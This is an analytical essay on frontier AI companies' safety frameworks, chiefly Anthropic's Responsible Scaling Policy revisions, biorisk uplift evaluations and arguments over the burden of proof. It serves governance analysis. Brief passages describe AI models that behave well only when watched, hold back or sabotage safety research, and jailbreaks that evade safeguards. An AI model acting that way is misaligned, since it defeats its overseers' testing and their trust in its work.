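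Companies also promise to write entire policies later. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic planned to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, which regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. It is easier to hold Anthropic to its promise, because anyone can check after the deadline whether the framework exists.

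Laws are starting to make the wording of these policies matter more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. This could make companies take their policies more seriously, but it gives them a reason to write policies that are hard to violate.

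Laws can also fill gaps in companies' safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document to explain how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union. The document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Neither is a category on the main list in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from that framework a year earlier. Outside requirements seem to have brought back a question that the company had chosen to handle elsewhere.

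### The case for agreeing in advance

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and made the best-known case for them a year later in the Carnegie Endowment primer. One reason they appealed to him was that people who disagree about timing can still sign them. In the earlier worked example, the harm is 100 and the loss from restricting is 20. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 5% should oppose restricting now, because the expected harm is only 5, while someone who puts it at 60% should support it. Once the danger is certain, both would restrict, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. They can therefore agree today to restrict at that point, without settling whose estimate is right.

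Karnofsky expected other benefits even before any model met the condition. A company that expects a capability within a few years can work out which staff it will need and hire them in advance. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models. A commitment also gives test designers a specific capability to test for. If the worry is a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, the ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and see how far they got. Researchers can't safely run that experiment, but they can substitute a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the future model to find out which steps need the most help.

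He also hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as trials for later regulation. Companies would try different tests and safeguards and find out which were practical, and regulators could build on what they learned. On this view, gaps in the early policies are acceptable because companies are supposed to learn how to fill them.

Critics object that a company can leave so many decisions open that it commits to nothing specific. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, judged the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

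This objection counts against Karnofsky's argument, because the agreement he describes depends on the "then" as much as the "if". Suppose two people sign a promise to use adequate safeguards once a model can help make biological weapons. One thinks a filter that stops nine attempts in ten is adequate, while the other wants a filter that a team of experts has spent months attacking without success. They have postponed their disagreement to a bad time, when a model is waiting for release.

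Karnofsky's example is better on this point than most of the company policies. To check that a determined user would fail to get the dangerous advice, he suggests a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards and approves them only if it can't. The company could still choose its filters later, but it would have decided in advance what kind of proof it needed. This answers much of the objection, because a company in 2024 could decide who would attack the filter, how long they would have, and whether they would come from outside the company, even though it couldn't know which filter would work best in 2027.

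The answer is weaker for dangers that come from the model itself. If a model may recognize tests and behave well only while people are watching, a red team's failure to provoke bad behavior proves much less. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' plans for preventing loss of control were mostly open research directions. Companies don't yet know what standard to set for these dangers, and one that set a confident standard now might be wrong. It is probably more honest to leave the standard unspecified and commit to halting until it is settled, as OpenAI did for Critical models. Critics would still be right that the company hasn't said what safety requires, but it would have committed not to continue until it finds out.

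### Scoring the policies

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much the policies commit companies to. In December 2025, they scored twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%.

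An imaginary company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap varied a lot between parts of the policies.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if a company copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
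| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting tolerances | 17% | 39% |

The scores rate companies' written policies. A company may do more than it has written down, and one that ignored its own excellent rules would still score well. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that its models are 34% safe, or four times as safe as Cohere's. Stelling and colleagues mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmark, so someone who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI will care less about a low score. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study predates both Anthropic's restructured policy and OpenAI's handling of Astra, so some of the individual scores are probably out of date.

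Even so, companies can't easily dismiss the 54% figure, because every practice that counts toward it was already in at least one AI company's policy. This weakens the claim that stronger commitments would be premature, but it doesn't prove that any one company could adopt all the practices at once, since some may be expensive or work badly together.

The differences between the rows also help separate reasonable deferrals from convenient ones. Even the imaginary company scores only 39% on analyzing risks, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do parts of this well. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company began to accept more risk.

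Governance is different because other industries worked out much of it long ago. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can appoint an auditor without knowing what future models will do, so the usual reason for postponing safety decisions doesn't apply.

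## Whether the evidence arrives when the capability does

A company that postpones a safety decision usually expects to know more by the time it has to decide. Biological risk is a good test of that expectation because AI companies identified the danger early and set thresholds for it, and researchers have since run large experiments on it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not concluded that it could. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" in its announcement, which Ho and Berg (2025) quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations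 of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

One of the tests behind this judgment gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the internet group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. That was below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set for ASL-3. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, and a score at the top of that range would have put the ratio at about 3. On the other hand, every participant made critical mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, reached a ratio of only 1.7, and Anthropic left it at ASL-2.

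Anthropic treated a near miss as a reason to apply the safeguards, which seems right because the test wasn't precise enough to distinguish 2.5 from 3. Someone who wanted to avoid the safeguards could have cited the 2.8 as a reason not to apply them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, when Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, it still didn't know whether the danger was real. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

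This happens because most quick tests can help rule out a danger but can't confirm one. They typically consist of questions about biology or laboratory methods. A model that can't answer them probably can't guide anyone through the work, so a low score is reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that a novice could build anything with the model's help.

For a few years, low scores were enough to suggest that models posed little danger, but then the models overtook the experts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22%, and it beat the human baseline on all four parts of a broader test of laboratory biology. At that point a test is saturated, and Anthropic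 would learn almost nothing new about the danger from a still higher score.

The Risk Report gives three reasons why Anthropic couldn't translate such scores into a level of risk, and harder exam questions wouldn't resolve any of them. Anthropic doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from text. And Anthropic has to test models on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

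Switching on the safeguards also reduced Anthropic's need for an answer. It now requires ASL-3 for any model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and it saves its more expensive participant trials for weaker models, where the result could still change which safeguards apply. That is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, but it meant that Anthropic was still reporting the 2.53 for Opus 4 as the figure for its strongest models nine months later, after it had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Other companies and governments, which had made no such decision, still needed the evidence.

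### The laboratory trial

Anthropic said it had sought better evidence by supporting an extensive laboratory trial, which it didn't name. This was probably the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, six days before Anthropic's announcement. They thank employees of Anthropic and several other AI companies for help with the trial's design and operation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund it.

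Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them the techniques, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

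The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Other results were less clearly reassuring. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

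The range is so wide partly because few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, it would have needed roughly 640 participants, about four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The obvious explanation for the difference is that a chatbot can't teach hands-on skills. It fits this explanation that both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

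However, that may be only part of it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. The trial's reassuring result should hold for later models if the main obstacle was the participants' lack of manual skill, but if it was bad advice, the result was already going out of date when Hong and colleagues published it.

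### Studies take longer than models

According to METR, where one of the trial's senior researchers works, AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the trial's last few weeks. The project cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

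METR's work on software suggests how much AI capabilities can change during a study. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that largely involve software. At that rate, it would grow about 5.7 times during a nine-month study, so if the best models could handle four-hour tasks at the start, they could handle tasks of about 23 hours by the end.

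This illustrates the speed of progress but doesn't measure biological ability. A model can do a software task entirely on a computer, where a program can often check the result, whereas keeping cells alive takes a person, a laboratory and several weeks. In the trial, the participants who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it least. The help that models give novices might therefore have grown far more slowly than the time horizon. Or it might have jumped, if wrong advice was the main obstacle and the newer models stopped giving it.

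Hong and colleagues suggest strengthening the trial's weak statistics with larger pilot studies or more weeks in the laboratory, but either would delay the results further. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, to check how well the quick tests predict real performance. Companies would still use the quick tests for each model between trials. The post limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. After a bad result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one people have already downloaded. In the terms of the earlier worked example, regular trials raise d, the chance of detection, but not r, the ability to act on it.

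Some of the evidence keeps its value. Experts used to disagree about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and the internet group has given them a baseline that won't change with the next model release. That baseline will make a later trial that finds a 15-point advantage for AI much easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of this convergence may have come from people moving toward the group's view, but it suggests that a study can reduce disagreement without settling the question.

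The evidence can be ambiguous outside biology too, even for evaluators with good access. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. It reported that most of the relevant tests were saturated and that the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

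METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of confidential material, much of which had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily interpret it themselves.

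### Learning from more advanced systems

The case for waiting is still serious, because some dangers can't be studied before the systems that pose them exist. For example, a model too weak to recognize a test can't deliberately do badly on it, so researchers couldn't have observed that behavior in early chatbots. Safeguards designed too early may also be designed for the wrong kind of system, which was Anthropic's reason for leaving ASL-4 blank in 2023.

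AI might also speed up safety research. AI companies plan to use their models this way, and if the models could do a decade of safety research in a year, even a short delay could be extremely valuable. AI could also make safety research productive enough to satisfy both promises in Li Gan's model.

AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up the work of making AI more capable. Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the research needed to make it safe would take 60 months. If AI makes both kinds of work three times faster, the capability arrives in 8 months, and still only 24 months' worth of the safety research is done. For the safety research to finish in time, AI would have to speed it up 2.5 times as much as it speeds up capabilities. Or the company could hold capabilities where they are and put its models to work on safety, which at triple speed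 would take 20 months. So the plan to let AI solve the problem is a much better reason to slow down at a certain point than to keep going.

People would also have to trust the results. The February Risk Report describes several ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe through sabotage. In the first, a model holds back its best work on safety research, and in the second, it sabotages that research outright. Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" at the time. It has since raised its estimate to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

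The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that learning how to make a superintelligent AI reliably pursue the goals people intend will take much longer than the companies' plans allow. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, that AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland doesn't expect researchers to solve the problem with high confidence within a year or two, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI help, which Lifland calls "nebulous". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would probably require an international agreement because the US lead over China is much shorter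 than that.

Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland welcomes the idea, but the AI Futures Project's modeling suggests that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Participants in the biology trial spent roughly that long in the laboratory, and the trial also required a year of preparation and months of analysis.

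Nobody has measured how much AI accelerates safety research, so "many years" is a judgment, and Lifland could be too pessimistic. But the lack of measurement is at least as much of a problem for anyone relying on the acceleration. The two sides disagree partly about who should have to produce the evidence.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is ambiguous, the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. The table applies three rules to the pooled estimate from the biology trial.

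| What someone has to show | What Hong and colleagues found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| That AI helps novices, before anyone restricts it | The 95% range includes no effect | No restriction |
| That AI doesn't double novices' success, before a company releases it | The 95% range reaches 2.62 | Restriction |
| Whether AI is more likely than not to help | An 85.5% chance that it helps | Restriction, if any help is enough |

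The threshold also matters. If it were set at a tripling of success, the mid-2025 models would have passed under the second rule too. So when a company states in advance how much help is too much, the result depends less on who bears the burden of proof, though this can't eliminate the problem.

Something like the first two rows happened in practice. Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself, so uncertainty was enough to keep the safeguards on for its models. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. But they would have needed convincing that the risk was high, and Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty made its case weak. In effect, the burden of proof determines what happens by default when the evidence is unclear.

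The earlier worked example suggests who should bear the burden of proof. With a harm of 100 and a restriction that costs 20, restricting is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 20%. If regulators had to be 95% sure of danger before acting, they would do nothing at a 50% chance, accepting an expected loss of 50 to save 20. If developers instead had to be 95% sure of safety, a 10% chance of danger would block them, at a cost of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Neither rule is always right, but requiring proof of safety makes more sense the less a safeguard costs relative to the harm. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. Halting development would cost far more, so the same evidence supports it less well unless the possible harm is also much larger.

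Some critics think companies have in practice put the burden on everyone else by trusting their own tests too much. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five companies' policies from early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the essay as its authors' own view.

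Collman and colleagues base their main point on Anthropic's 2023 admission that a test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet the policies describe what will happen when a model "reaches" a threshold, as though the company would know. Collman and colleagues add the missing words to the policies, so that safeguards apply to models that the company *assesses* as posing a severe risk.

They want companies to estimate the separate chances of failing to anticipate, detect or contain a danger, as well as the risk that would remain after every safeguard. Even small chances add up, so if each of those three failures had an independent 10% probability, at least one would occur 27% of the time. None of the five policies included such estimates or a process for making them. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its policy because it didn't understand the danger well enough, but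 it also promised a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat.

The lower-bound argument is hard to dispute, but it applies to what a model can do, not to what a person can do with it. In the biology trial, high test scores made the models look more useful to novices than they were, so errors can go in either direction. Another fair objection is that any figure for an unanticipated danger would be a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but think a stated guess is better than an unstated assumption that the risk is negligible. People can at least give estimates for known dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

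Anthropic faces the same problem at its next biological threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams developing new weapons. Such teams may already be interested in Anthropic's models. The company has reported blocking possible attempts to use them to build biological weapons, and an outside reviewer quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described some of the users as state-sponsored weapons developers.

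In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, though with substantial uncertainty. The model had already scored 60% on one test of creative biology, compared with 14% for biologists with PhDs. Slower tests with human experts were more reassuring. In one, experts used the model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. They made an average of 5.6 critical mistakes, well above the 1.8 Anthropic needed to rule out the danger. The company hadn't extended its ASL-3 filters to all the uses that might matter here, partly because that could obstruct valuable medical and biological research.

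Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, objected that most of the case depended on human testing that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Even if ten experts each tried a dangerous task and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With three experts, it could be as high as 63%.

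## What happened when the postponed decisions came due

Anthropic's scaling policy is the oldest of its kind. The company published nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026, so readers can compare what it promised to decide later with what it eventually did. Broadly, it built the safeguards it had described in detail and gave up on the ones it had left unspecified. But the lack of detail may not be the main reason it gave up on them, since they were also much harder to build.

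### The deadline for ASL-4

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before it started training any ASL-3 model, and it set similar deadlines for later levels. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter within a year or two. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a model overshot a level during training, senior staff would lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

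Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came out in October 2024. Anthropic was still working on the thresholds that would call for ASL-4, and the deadline hadn't arrived because it hadn't yet applied ASL-3 to any model. The new version replaced the 2023 requirement to pause if safeguards weren't ready with a requirement to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve stopgap measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards.

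Anthropic kept a narrower duty to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise these policies, quotes version 2.2 on models still in training. If one became as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. Zhu also found that Anthropic left the switch from pausing to interim measures out of its list of changes for version 2.0. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the new version more flexible but said the company was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was arguably true, since any interim measure had to be as good as the safeguard it replaced. But Anthropic would judge that for itself, and outsiders can verify a pause much more easily than an equivalent level of assurance.

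Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the escape clause also grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, it could loosen them if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then also have to press the US government to act.

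In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next level by the time it reached the current one, saying that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3. Under the old promise, the tests for the next level would have been due by then.

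Anthropic's reason had some merit. A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate AI research, so there may be no such thing as an ASL-4 model in general. In version 2.1, Anthropic also did part of the promised work, adding a threshold for models that could greatly help moderately resourced state weapons programs and giving more detail on the safeguards for automated AI research. But it had removed its own deadline shortly before it came due, and according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards themselves.

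### The safeguards Anthropic built

ASL-3 went better. Version 1.0 had described it over several pages. For example, leading experts would spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get dangerous help from a model, and Anthropic could deploy the model only if they failed. Anthropic would also keep users' requests and the model's answers for at least 30 days, in case of an emergency. It switched the ASL-3 safeguards on twenty months after publishing version 1.0.

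Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) without something very much like the policy. The protection covers only certain uses, mainly chemical and biological weapons. It relies on filters called classifiers, which Anthropic's researchers prioritized largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

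Besides inventing the classifiers, the company needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the same protections running on partners' platforms. These people had different managers, and many had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks the policy helped because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. He isn't neutral, but his praise is more credible because he was arguing for replacing the policy at the time. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

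Karnofsky considers the security work a more mixed success. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a long list of planned controls, including the use of fake model weights as bait for intruders and a rule that more than one person must authorize access to the real weights. In practice, much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes copying out a large model slow. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

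Even for this well-described level, staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop skilled employees who already had authorized access to the weights. With version 2.2, in the same month that ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic also settled the last open question in the easier direction just as the requirement came due.

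### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its general commitment to pause. Until then, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

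Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a process for staff to report violations, and the requirement that its board approve changes to the policy. For more dangerous capabilities, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protecting weights against theft by well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states, became a recommendation, as did making a "strong argument" that a highly capable model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would work toward these recommendations but would not commit to following them on its own. It also stopped trying to specify the later ASLs, because it had found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

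Some of the smaller removals were easy to miss. Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances and a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but didn't yet have a threshold. The company had used that list to track questions it had postponed. Zhu found no mention of its removal in Anthropic's explanation of the new version.

The main additions were the public roadmap of safety goals and the regular Risk Reports. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside review is required only if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research.

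Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

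According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing. The old policy would have required it to keep its strong safeguards, while the new one lets it continue without them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies, so it will probably rarely have to delay.

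Four more versions followed, and none of the changes Anthropic lists for them restores the commitment to pause. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the latest in mid-November. It requires public Risk Reports to show where Anthropic has removed material, which helps outside readers. But it also cuts the number of employees who must see the full text, from all regular-clearance staff under version 3.0 to at least 200 people.

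### A trigger that kept moving

Anthropic also revised the triggers for these decisions. In 2023, a model that passed half of the autonomy tests would have needed ASL-3. From version 2.0, the same ability led only to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought models at that level needed ASL-3. This is a legitimate result of waiting, since people who postpone a decision to learn more should sometimes find that they were too cautious.

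The threshold for AI that automates AI research is harder to assess, because Anthropic introduced or changed it in five versions over 21 months.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
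| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Revised again, "to better track the threat model of concern" |

Some of these changes made the threshold clearer. In version 3.1, for example, Anthropic explained what it meant by doubling the rate of progress. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of growth into one, for an increase of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9). This is much clearer than "dramatic acceleration", but Anthropic would still have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

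On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. Crossing the removed threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the main dangers from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them. The company had already decided to write reports on sabotage risk for its strongest models, partly to avoid depending on this judgment, so the removal probably mattered less in practice than the timing suggests.

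### Why the distant levels failed

Karnofsky led the rewrite, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. According to him, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed the next thresholds in biology and AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. He cites the research organization RAND, which considers the very highest level of security currently impossible and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

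Karnofsky thinks this also damaged the preparations. The work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused because people could see how to finish it. For ASL-4, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or keep making gradual improvements and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

This suggests that cost and feasibility explain more than the missing definitions do. The policy's history supports that reading. In version 2.0, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements less specific by replacing many of the individual controls with descriptions of the results it wanted, but it still built ASL-3. It gave up on protection against theft by states, even though that goal was fairly clear. Feasibility may also partly explain why some safeguards were better defined, since a company can more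 easily describe a safeguard in detail if it already has some idea how to build it.

Leaving ASL-4 blank probably still did some harm, because it hid how demanding the safeguards would be. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable" with enough investment and planning. The table beneath that statement showed that it already expected to need security against state-level attackers for models that could automate AI research. Sixteen months later the company said it could not commit to such measures alone. If Anthropic had seriously tried in 2023 to write down what ASL-4 would require, it might have discovered the problem before promising to pause if it couldn't meet the requirements. But two levels at one company are too few to separate the effect of a vague requirement from the effect of one that is hard to meet.

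Anthropic's own policy also put pressure on its testing. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "enormous" pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Outsiders can only partly check those calls, especially when the test results are ambiguous. METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion about automated research. This shows how much room for judgment there was, though not that the conclusion was wrong.

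The chance of detecting a danger (d) and the chance of still being able to act on it (r) may be linked when a company tests its own models, though the earlier worked example treated them as independent. The harsher the required response, the more reason staff have to decide that the trigger hasn't been met, so a stricter promise can make detection less reliable. Possible remedies are to soften the response, as Anthropic did, or to let someone outside the company judge the tests.

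### Whether Anthropic had made a promise

Critics of version 3.0 complained that Anthropic had led people to expect a binding commitment. Much of the evidence for this comes from the company's own documents. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the UK government's proposals for AI companies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and added that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. As late as May 2025, the policy's opening line called it a public commitment. Employees also had reason to take this seriously, since that version said the company would prepare internal stakeholders for possible pauses.

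In 2023 Anthropic had rejected part of the argument it would later make. In a footnote to version 1.0, it said it would not judge the danger of its models relative to competitors' models, because this could start a race to the bottom. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Although the footnote dealt with how to classify models and didn't promise never to consider competitors, its readers would have been surprised by Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026.

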